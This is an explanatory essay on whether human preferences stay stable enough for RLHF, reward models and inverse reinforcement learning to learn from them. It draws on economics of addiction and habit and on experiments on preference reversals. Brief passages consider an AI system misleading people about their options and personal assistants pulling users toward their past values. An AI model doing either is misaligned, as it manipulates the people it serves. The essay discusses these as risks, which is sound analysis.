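# Whether human preferences and constraints are stable enough to be elicited and modelled in AI alignment

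## What alignment methods assume about the people they learn from

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Nobody can write all of that down as a program, so developers mostly learn it from data. They ask people which of two answers is better, or record what people do, then fit a mathematical function to the results and use it to guide the AI system's training. This works only if people's wants stay the same between when they are measured and when the system acts on them. Many psychologists doubt that they do. Some development economists and philosophers add that the limits people live under also change, and that past limits affect what people want now.

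### Preferences, constraints and choice sets

A household has no refrigerator and would like one. Its *preference* is its ranking of options by what its members want, whether or not they can have them, and it ranks a home with a refrigerator above the same home without one. A *constraint* is anything that limits which options they can take. The price may be too high, the shop may refuse them credit, the wiring may not carry the load, or custom may leave large purchases to a relative who is away. The *choice set* is the set of options the constraints leave open at the moment of choosing, which this month are going without or buying ice. *Elicitation* means finding out preferences or constraints by asking questions or observing choices.

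If an interviewer asks the family whether they would like a refrigerator, they say yes. An analyst who has only the shop's sales records sees that the family never buys one, but cannot tell whether they don't want one or can't get one. This is because a choice shows only how people rank the options available to them.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a machine gets the choice set wrong. In their opening example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grid worlds, many such mistakes did no harm to the robot's later behaviour. The most harmful mistakes occurred when the best option was in the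 assumed choice set but not in the real one, and the real one also included options that the robot had left out. An analyst makes much the same mistake by assuming that the family could have bought the refrigerator, without knowing that they share a neighbour's.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The best-known way of learning from people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the present method, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and marked which clip showed the better behaviour. They could also mark the two as equal or as impossible to compare, and the researchers discarded the pairs that could not be compared. Each answer took three to five seconds, and each experiment used between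 half an hour and five hours of human time. To train chatbots, developers have people compare two replies to the same prompt instead.

The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each clip or reply a score. Write rA and rB for the scores of A and B. The model turns them into a prediction about the person:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A gap of 1.10 in favour of A gives 75 per cent, and a gap of 2.94 gives 95 per cent. Bradley and Terry published this rule in 1952. The Elo rating system in chess is closely related and uses the difference between two players' points to predict who will win.

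Fitting starts from arbitrary scores. For each comparison in the data, the computer calculates the probability that the current scores assign to the answer the person gave. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.11 for an answer the model rated at 90 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 2.30 at 10 per cent. The computer then adjusts the model repeatedly to reduce the total penalty. If the same pair comes up many times and the model is flexible enough, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share p of times that people chose A. The fitted gap is then rA − rB = ln(p/(1 − p)). The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding five points to every score leaves them unchanged. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system so that its behaviour earns high scores from the reward model.

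The formula allows for inconsistent answers but treats them all as chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95 per cent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of data collection as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on the human H, the example x and random noise ε. The account assumes that H's desires are consistent with a single reward function. The expression has no term for the date, the person's circumstances or the wording of the question.

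### What an average hides

Suppose a person chooses A over B 95 per cent of the time when fed and 55 per cent of the time when hungry. Half of the comparisons come from each state, but the data do not record which state each came from.

| State | Share of comparisons | Chooses A | Reward gap, rA − rB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 50% | 95% | 2.94 |
| Hungry | 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Pooled data | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

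The fitted gap of 1.10 does not match this person's real gap at any time of day. It also differs from the average of the two real gaps, which is 1.57, because the formula is nonlinear. It predicts 75 per cent at all times, which is 20 points too low after a meal and 20 points too high before one. The fitted gap also depends on when the questions were asked. If four fifths of them had been asked when the person was hungry, the pooled rate would be 63 per cent and the fitted gap 0.53, with no change in the person.

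More data of the same kind would not help. A pooled rate of 75 per cent fits this person, but it fits equally well someone who chooses A three times in four in every state, or someone who always chooses A when fed and tosses a coin when hungry. In statistical terms, the separate gaps are not *identifiable* from the pooled data. Casper and colleagues cite a proof of the general result that binary comparisons without further context cannot identify a mixture of reward functions. Here, recording when the person last ate would be enough, because one unchanging function with hunger as an input recovers both gaps exactly.

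The pooled model in this example ranks the two options correctly, but a pooled model can also rank them wrongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but does not reach the model. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted model records this effect of income, which is a constraint, as a preference, and training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

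In their main theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, the fitted scores rank options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, each one beats the others. This ranking does not reflect how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and at 0 in the rest. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, although B's average value is 4. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a spread of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide spread is a sign that something is missing from the data, but it does not show what.

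### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Alignment methods can learn from what people do as well as what they say. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns points to situations and actions, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most points. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from a record of the behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out three methods for doing this and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero points to everything fits any behaviour, since no action earns more than another. As a rule of thumb, they picked the function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.

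Real people also make mistakes, so researchers often assume noisy choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become more likely to choose the option they value most. With two options and β = 1, this is the pairwise formula. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the whole approach to the economic theory of revealed preference, which derives what people want from what they choose. The probabilities must add up to one across the choice set, so anyone who applies the rule must first decide what the person could have done, and this is where the household's missing refrigerator matters.

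A robot that settles early on the wrong reward function will keep pursuing it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) therefore treats learning as a game between two players who receive the same reward. The human knows the parameter θ that determines the reward, while the robot has only a probability distribution over θ, which it updates as it watches the human act. If the human wants coffee, the robot should learn to fetch it for them rather than to want coffee itself.

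Their worked example is a workshop in which each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. If θ is 0.52, the human very slightly prefers paperclips and, ignoring the robot, would make two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considered every θ equally likely and expected the human to ignore it would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make ninety paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, worth 0.04 less, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes fifty of each, worth 50. Good teaching therefore differs from ordinary behaviour, and a robot that interprets all behaviour as ordinary learns less.

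The robot in this game remains uncertain about the reward parameters θ and keeps learning about them, but θ itself never changes. The definition calls them "static reward parameters", and the game draws θ once, before play begins, so evidence from the first day and from the thousandth bears on the same value. The reward can still vary with circumstances, because it depends on the state of the world as well as on θ. A designer who includes hunger in that state can use one θ to describe a person both when fed and when hungry. Economists do something similar with *state variables*, quantities such as savings, health or habit that sum up a person's past as far as it affects present choices. The *static-preference assumption* is that one unchanging reward function describes a person throughout. It can be a strong assumption or a fairly weak one, depending on what the designer lets the function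 take as input.

### Four meanings of "stable"

People who argue about whether preferences are stable often mean different things by "stable". Suppose an interviewer asks the household in March to rank a refrigerator against a motorcycle, and asks again in April in the same words. If the answers match, the ranking is stable over time. Researchers measure this as *retest reliability*, which is how closely people's answers agree when they are asked the same question again.

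The interviewer could also ask the family, on one afternoon, to choose between the two goods and then to state the most it would pay for each. If the family chooses the refrigerator but would pay more for the motorcycle, its ranking depends on how the question is asked. This is what one would expect of a *constructed preference*, which people form while answering.

Preferences may also change with circumstances. The family may rank the goods one way after the harvest and another way in the lean months before it. Like the hungry person's choices, this need not be irrational. A more troubling possibility is an *adaptive preference*, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit a restricted set of options, as when a family that has gone without a refrigerator for twenty years stops wanting one.

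Last, the order of events may matter. Suppose two farming households each go through one good harvest and one serious illness. One has the harvest first and pays the doctor from its savings. The other has the illness first, sells its ox to pay the doctor, and then ploughs less land when the good year arrives. The same events leave the two families with different means because they came in a different order, which economists call *path dependence*. One would have to find out separately whether the families also want different things.

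Evidence that preferences are stable in one sense can be weak evidence that they are stable in another. Suppose a person's answers are independent draws, and two answers to the same question agree about 90 per cent of the time when the person has eaten and about half the time when the person is hungry. The hungry answers vary because the person is then nearly indifferent between the options, even though the underlying strength of preference in that state stays the same. The 90 per cent agreement also does not show how the person chooses when hungry. Developers who train a chatbot on last year's comparisons need several kinds of stability at once, because the labels came from people at work, answering a particular form of question, some time before anyone used the product.

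### Where current practice assumes a fixed person

The pairwise formula is still in daily use, although the experiments with Atari games and imaginary staples are now old. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains on preference data uses pairwise rankings, reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer, with the Bradley-Terry penalty. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the AI system directly on the pairs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Other parts of post-training use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests, and depend far less on human preferences.

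Anthropic also trains towards a written target. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company says that one goal of post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was for the model to agree with those values. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Because a model makes those rankings using a written document, an annotator's hunger or fatigue does not directly affect them. But a document is also a fixed target until its writers revise it.

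In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper from July, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) identify two ways in which AI systems can treat preferences as static. First, developers may train a model towards one fixed set of values, behaviours or preferences. RLHF and direct preference optimisation both do this, because their training signal dates from when the data were collected and does not update by itself after release. Second, personal assistants do update their estimate of the user's preferences, but they take the current estimate as the target and so may hold the user to it.

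To explore the consequences, the three researchers built a mathematical model of users with personal assistants. At each step, the assistant's estimate of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. The user's values move a fraction w of the way towards whatever suits current social conditions and a fraction α towards the assistant's estimate, so α represents the assistant's influence. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, a single user's values eventually lag behind what suits those conditions by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the lag equals forty steps of drift, compared with twenty if the assistant has no influence. An assistant that updated its estimate fully at every step would reduce the lag to twenty-two steps.

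These numbers follow from equations, one of which assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so they illustrate a possible risk but don't measure how strong the pull really is. The model also treats social change as the right direction to follow. The three researchers concede that this fails when a society drifts towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that an assistant that kept people close to their older values might then help them.

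Casper and colleagues had already written in 2023 that people have "context-dependent preferences that evolve over time". They classed the difficulty of capturing these preferences in a reward function as a fundamental problem of RLHF, meaning one that no method still recognisable as RLHF could fully solve. They considered it a borderline case, because better modelling would help. Their revised account of data collection drops the noise term and makes feedback depend on which human answers, what that person can see, and the context at the time. Lambert likewise teaches that preferences drift during and after labelling and vary with how the question is framed. Tan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant.

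The people who build and study these systems accept that human beings change, but they disagree about how much is lost by modelling them as if they didn't. One view is that preferences are stable enough to learn, because most apparent shifts are noise or changes of circumstance, and a model that accounts for circumstances will find a stable ranking underneath. A second view is that people form many of their preferences while answering, so the way a question is asked affects the answer, and there is often no existing ranking to discover. A third is that deprivation and institutions shape both what people want and what they are able to do, so a ranking taken today partly reflects the limits a person has lived under.

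## The view that preferences are stable enough to learn

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) argues that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including prices that no shop displays. If a person takes up smoking, learns to enjoy opera or changes brands after seeing an advertisement, Stigler and Becker consider it a "convenient crutch" to say that the person's tastes have changed. Their title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes, which most people understand to mean that tastes are personal and beyond reason. Stigler and Becker use it to mean that there is nothing to argue about, because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

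Their thesis is that a person's tastes change little over time and that different people's tastes are much alike. Alignment researchers need only the first claim, since they can fit a separate function for each person or group. If that claim is right, the static-preference assumption does little harm, provided that the function receives the right inputs.

### How fixed tastes can produce changing behaviour

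In Stigler and Becker's theory, a household combines market goods with time and skill to produce the things it actually wants, such as a meal or the enjoyment of music. Each of these things has a *shadow price*, the household's cost of producing one more unit. The shadow price can change even when market prices stay the same.

Suppose a novice listener whose time is worth 20 dollars an hour gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of music, at a cost of 20 dollars. After years of listening, an hour yields two units, and the cost per unit falls to 10 dollars. The listener now consumes more musical enjoyment because it has become cheaper to produce. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill a form of "consumption capital". Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose and so makes euphoria more expensive. If the user's demand for euphoria barely responds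 to its price, the user takes more heroin but gets less euphoria from it.

They explain habit by the time and effort it takes to make decisions. Comparing suppliers takes time, so it often makes sense to go back to the last one. They explain in the same way why old people adapt less than young people to a permanent change in their surroundings. Old people have skills suited to the earlier conditions and fewer years to benefit from learning new skills, so adapting less need not mean they are more attached to tradition.

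Stigler and Becker treat advertising as changing buyers' beliefs about a product while leaving their tastes unchanged, whether the new beliefs are true or false. Suppose a buyer thinks a 10-dollar jar of cream provides two units of smoother skin, at 5 dollars each. If an advertisement persuades the buyer that it provides two and a half, the perceived price per unit falls to 4 dollars, but the taste for smooth skin stays the same. By this accounting, an AI system could mislead people about their options without changing their preferences, so stability in this sense does not protect users from manipulation.

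### An example with a stock of past smoking

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the idea into a full mathematical model. They write a person's utility as a function of present consumption and of a state variable S, which past consumption builds up and time wears down. The following example keeps the idea and simplifies the mathematics. Let x be the number of packs of cigarettes a person smokes in a week, and let

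u(x, S) = (1 + 0.5S)x − x²/2 − 3S

The first term makes smoking more rewarding for someone who has smoked a lot. The second makes each further pack less rewarding than the last, and the third is the harm from past smoking. A pack costs 3 in units of utility. Each week the stock loses 30 per cent and gains the packs smoked that week, so next week's stock is 0.7S + x.

Someone who ignores the future smokes until a little more is worth exactly what it costs. This happens when 1 + 0.5S − x = 3, which gives x = 0.5S − 2, or no smoking if that number is negative. Suppose two people have this utility function and the same wealth and prices. One begins with a stock of 8. The other begins with 12 because of a recent stressful period, which Becker and Murphy treat as a direct addition to the stock.

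| Week | Stock, first person | Packs | Stock, second person | Packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 |

After six weeks, the first person has almost stopped smoking, while the second smokes 50% more than at the start. The tipping point is a stock of 10, at which three packs a week replace what wears off. Smoking dies out if the stock is below that level and grows if it is above, until something outside this simple formula stops it. If the price fell to 2.5, the tipping point would drop to 7.5 and the first person's smoking would grow as well. Becker and Murphy use this kind of tipping point to explain how a temporary experience, such as fighting in Vietnam, can leave a person permanently addicted. They note that most veterans who became addicted to drugs there stopped after returning home.

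The same function can also reverse a comparison. The utility of buying four packs this week, after paying for them, exceeds that of buying none by 2S − 16. Under the pairwise formula used for reward models, a person chooses the four packs 12 per cent of the time with a stock of 7 and 88 per cent of the time with a stock of 9. A reward model without access to S would treat this difference as a complete change in preference.

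Becker and Murphy's addicts also look ahead. Suppose the second person plans for two weeks and gives both equal weight. Taking next week's harm into account, this person buys 2.8 packs in the first week instead of 4. If the shop announces that next week's price will be 3.6, the first week's purchase falls further, to 2.4, because smoking now would feed a habit that is about to become more expensive. Someone who ignores the future buys 4 in either case. Becker and Murphy use this feature to answer critics who say their theory differs only in wording from one in which tastes change. Many rival theories describe an addict as several personalities fighting for control, whereas theirs describes one consistent plan in which expected events affect what the person does today.

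They did give up some of the uniformity that Stigler and Becker claimed, since their model lets people differ in how heavily they discount the future. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, which estimates demand for cigarettes separately by age and education, found that younger and less educated people behave much more short-sightedly.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

A critic can object that S could contain anything. If S takes a new value every day, and u(x, S) is highest at each value for whatever the person did that day, then the function never changes and fits every choice, but it predicts nothing about tomorrow. Gene Callahan complained in 2001 in Mises Daily, a think tank's online column, that Stigler and Becker had ruled out changes in taste by definition. Stigler and Becker had anticipated part of this objection, writing that their thesis could not be proved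 directly and that economists should judge it by whether it explained more than its rivals.

Economists who study habits reply that S can't be chosen so freely. In their models, a fixed rule determines S from recorded consumption, so the data can contradict the model. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) gives a test that doesn't assume a particular formula for utility. It checks whether any well-behaved utility function could make all of a household's recorded purchases optimal, given the prices, the interest rates and what the household smoked in the previous quarter. If the model lets habits depend on consumption as far back as the record goes, it can explain every purchase, and the test can't reject it.

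Crawford applied the method to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each observed for at most eight quarters. He compared the habit model with a static model, which requires only that each quarter's spending makes sense on its own, and a life-cycle model, which requires a consistent plan across quarters but leaves out habit. He also estimated how often each test would reject a household that chose at random. The last column shows 100 per cent minus those figures.

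| Model | Households that pass | Random choices that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Life-cycle plan, no habit | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Life-cycle plan, one quarter of habit | 24.4% | 24.6% |

Adding a memory of one quarter raised the pass rate fivefold, but it made the test just as easy for random choices to pass. On these figures, the habit model explains real households no better than it would explain random choices. However, the test allows for no errors, and the data use the same published prices and interest rate for every household. Crawford found that half of the households that failed would have passed with an interest rate within half a percentage point of the published one.

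Cigarette sales provide another kind of evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. A 10 per cent rise lasting only one period reduces smoking by 3 per cent in that period and 1.5 per cent in the next. It also reduces smoking by about 0.7 per cent in the period before the rise, as expected if smokers look ahead.

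The standard test for rational addiction checks whether consumption today is related to consumption in the periods just before and after, and it is too easy to pass. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to national or regional totals and got results suggesting that people are rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges. Their simulations showed that such results are likely whenever consumption changes slowly, since neighbouring periods then resemble each other for any number of reasons. Dragone and Raggi later showed that the milk result disappears with a different equation, which they found could distinguish addiction from mere persistence. Economists can therefore test the theory, but many of the results that supported it before then are weak evidence.

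Researchers can also measure changes in taste instead of ruling them out. In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013) developed a method for finding the smallest change in tastes that would make a person's recorded choices consistent. They used it to study how much of the change in tobacco consumption came from prices and how much from tastes. Measuring change seems a better starting point for alignment than assuming that all tastes are stable or that none are, because tastes can change little for some choices and a lot for others.

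### When nobody has recorded the stock

Even a correct theory of this kind is of limited use to someone who cannot observe S. Suppose a smoker buys 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 packs in three successive weeks at a constant price. The utility function above fits these purchases with a stock that grows from 12. A function with no stock fits them equally well if the smoker's liking for cigarettes grows a little each week. The smoker's preferences are stable under the first function but not under the second, so an analyst cannot identify the stable function from purchases and prices over such a short period.

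A long purchase record makes the stock easier to estimate. If the analyst has every purchase on file and knows that 30 per cent of the stock wears off each week, only the starting stock is unknown, and less than 3 per cent of it remains after ten weeks. The stressful period is harder to account for because it added to the stock but does not appear in the purchase record. A set of anonymous comparisons between chatbot replies usually includes neither a person's past choices nor events such as the stressful period, so even if a stable preference function exists, people using these data may have no way to find it.

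### Parameters that survive a change of policy

Economists have another reason to look for something fixed beneath behaviour. Governments want to know what people will do under untried rules, and past correlations are a poor guide. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the large statistical models of his day could not predict this, however well they forecast the next few quarters. His argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, was that their equations summarised how people had behaved under the old policy, and that a new policy would change the equations themselves because people act partly on what they expect to happen.

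One of his examples was consumer spending. Suppose households spend a share k of the income they expect to last and ignore temporary gains and losses. An economist who compares spending with current income will find a slope equal to k multiplied by the share of the variation in income that is lasting. If k is 0.9 and 80 per cent of the variation is lasting, the slope is 0.72. If the government then starts using temporary taxes and rebates, until only half of the variation is lasting, the slope falls to 0.45, although k is still 0.9. A forecast based on the old slope would badly overstate how much people spend out of a rebate.

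The remedy is *structural estimation*. The economist writes down what people are trying to achieve and what limits them, estimates the parameters of that description, and predicts what the same people would do under different limits. Economists call k and parameters like it *deep*, in the hope that they stay the same when policy changes. A preference function that stayed the same would be very valuable for alignment too, because AI systems often act in situations unlike those in which developers collected the data.

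Forecasters in the early 1970s kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors, and this worked well for short-term forecasts. Lucas also showed that they could succeed at this while knowing nothing about the long-run effects of a new policy. Similarly, a reward model that developers update every month may accurately predict next month's comparisons and still be wrong about what people would choose if they lost their jobs or gained a new right.

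Lucas's argument shows that surface patterns shift, but not that the tastes underneath them are stable. Structural economists assume that stability and then have to check it. Lucas's own strategy for evaluating policy may also be flawed. Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the logic of Lucas's critique applies to that strategy too.

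In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied structural estimation to alignment, testing whether language models weigh things as people do when simulating human decisions. They used survey data on how 4,307 Americans divided their day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. Their model gives each activity a weight that depends on a person's age, sex, education, earnings, race and marital status. Under the formula they chose, the best share of the day for an activity is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

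To test whether the parameters behind these weights were deep, Qi and colleagues changed the mix of earnings, ages, races and marital statuses in the data, then re-estimated their model and an ordinary regression. Changing the racial mix moved their parameters by 15 per cent and the regression coefficients by 75 per cent. Raising earnings moved them by 2.5 and 4.3 per cent respectively. These results are encouraging, but they did not come from following anyone through a change in pay or working hours. Qi and colleagues accept that their parameters may drift when preferences or institutions change, which sceptics expect to happen.

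### The practical case in alignment

A developer can accept all of these doubts and still think that preferences are stable enough to learn. People's answers are noisy, but the noise averages out over many answers. If each answer is right 70 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of twenty-five 98 per cent. This is a good reason not to conclude from a few inconsistent answers that a person has no preference.

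Averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Suppose people slightly prefer B, with a gap of 0.3, so that under neutral wording 43 per cent would choose A. If the wording actually used adds 0.5 to A's score, 55 per cent choose A and the developer ranks the two options in the wrong order. With 10,000 answers the sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so the developer will be very confident in the wrong ranking, and collecting more answers to the same question will increase that confidence.

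If preferences change, the system can ask again. This works well for slow changes, but a new answer doesn't show why it differs from the old one. If a user says in June that they no longer want news in the morning, the reason may be a change in their work schedule, their interests or the way the assistant asked the question. The assistant may also have helped to cause the change. In Stigler and Becker's theory, playing someone music for a year builds up their capacity to enjoy it, so an assistant that chooses the music also affects the capacity on which their later answers depend.

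A model can take context as an input, as in u(x, S). This works when developers know which facts matter and can record them, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person's situation produce 1,024 combinations, so 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over them leave fewer than a hundred for each. A model that assumes similar situations have similar effects needs less data, but its predictions for rare situations then depend on that assumption. Developers may reasonably record hunger or recent sleep, but many users would object to an assistant that kept a file on their divorce.

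Perhaps the most persuasive point is that many of the judgements needed for training are clear-cut. Nearly everyone prefers a correct dosage to a dangerous one, whether or not they are hungry and however the question is phrased. If 95 per cent of people choose the better answer, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds against it still leaves 92 per cent choosing it. A shift smaller than the gap between the options does not change their ranking, so the dispute about stability hardly matters for judgements like these.

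Shifts in people's preferences matter more as AI systems improve. When both replies in a comparison are correct and safe, people judge tone, length, or how far the assistant should defer to the user, and their preference for one reply becomes weak enough for a shift to reverse it. Reinforcement learning then carries the reversal into the system's behaviour, because it trains the system to favour whatever scores slightly higher in every reply. Developers who deliberately collect comparisons where their reward model is unsure will see more of these close calls than easy ones.

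### What would count against the view

A fair test has to specify what goes into S, and how it changes, before anyone looks at the new choices. Stigler and Becker wrote that their approach might have a problem if people kept behaving the same way while prices and incomes changed. An announced rise in the price of cigarettes allows a more precise test. If smokers do not cut down beforehand, Becker and Murphy's model of a forward-looking addict is wrong, although a short-sighted smoker with a stable utility function could still behave this way. The researcher would have to measure smoking rather than sales, since some people will stock up before the price rises.

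The structural argument would be weaker if parameters estimated under one policy repeatedly failed to predict choices under the next, and a simpler model with drifting tastes did better. Another test is to wait until a person's circumstances and measured stocks return to their earlier values, when the person's choices should return too. If they don't, either S omits something relevant or the person's preferences have changed. A defender can always add the missing variable afterwards, but the addition is justified only if it also predicts choices that weren't used to find it.

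The view has the most trouble explaining why people's preferences change with the wording of a question. Past consumption can't explain the change, because it barely differs between two questions asked on the same afternoon. Random error can't explain it either if people consistently choose a refrigerator over a motorcycle but would pay more for the motorcycle. A theorist could keep the function u fixed by treating wording as another component of S. But u would then rank options as described instead of the options themselves, and a developer would still have to decide which description reveals what the user wants.

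## The view that preferences are formed when people are asked

Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for ten years can say at once whether they prefer it to tea, but may have no ready answer when asked what cleaner air is worth to them, or which of two chatbot replies about a bereavement is better. Many psychologists think that people in this position put an answer together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments behind this view. Slovic argues that people may start from a number in the question and adjust it, pick the option that is best on the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common, rather than read such preferences off a "master list". Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, explain this by people's limited capacity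 to process information, which leads them to use whatever strategy suits the task.

The claim covers only some choices. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap, whom Dold and Lewis discuss in *Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy*, accepts that people sometimes have stable preferences that do not depend on context. But he thinks that for an important group of other decisions, there may be no correct preference for a policy to serve.

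### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If people consult a stored ranking, it should not matter whether a researcher asks them to choose between two things or to put a price on each. Slovic calls this principle *procedure invariance*. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested it with pairs of bets like these:

- The safer bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
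- The long shot gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

On average, the safer bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The table combines their answers for six pairs.

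| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| Total | 11.6% | 88.4% | 100% |

The students were evenly split when they chose between the bets, but they nearly always put the higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 later asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

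Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and then lowers it too little to account for the odds. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and can compare their odds directly. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported the explanation. The size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices. One student in a later experiment said the long shot seemed worth something different when seen alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

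### Why random error is not enough

People make mistakes, so some reversals would occur even if everyone had a fixed ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what mistakes alone could produce. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, and suppose that people sometimes misreport their preference when choosing and sometimes when pricing. The four percentages in the table then determine p(1 − p), whatever the two error rates are. They give about 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. At that maximum, where p is one half, mistakes would produce equal numbers of reversals in each direction, but 42.5 per cent of the students' responses were reversals in one direction and 3.1 per cent were reversals in the other. Economists have since built more elaborate models in which random variation in preferences produces lopsided reversals, but the variation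 they need is hard to justify.

Indifference does not explain the reversals either. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had answered every question three times. The student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points. A developer who saw only the choices would conclude that the student prefers the safer bet, while one who saw only the prices would conclude the opposite. Each would have three consistent answers, so more answers of either kind would not settle which is right.

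Such a person can lose points without playing either bet. At the final prices, the student would buy the long shot from the experimenter for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that back for 400. The experimenter would own both bets again and have gained 150 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students in the experiment where people played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this trading scheme, but two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

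### The economists' attempt to remove the effect

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen reasons why preference reversals might not matter to economists. For example, people might not have been trying, might have been bargaining when they named a selling price, or might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott offered incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, tested for bargaining and ran the sessions themselves, but the reversals remained. Other economists then raised the stakes, and one put the money on a desk in front of the participants, but many people still reversed their preferences.

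Lichtenstein and Slovic had meanwhile repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, as they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. For one typical pair of bets, 87 per cent of the gamblers who chose the safer one asked a higher price for the long shot.

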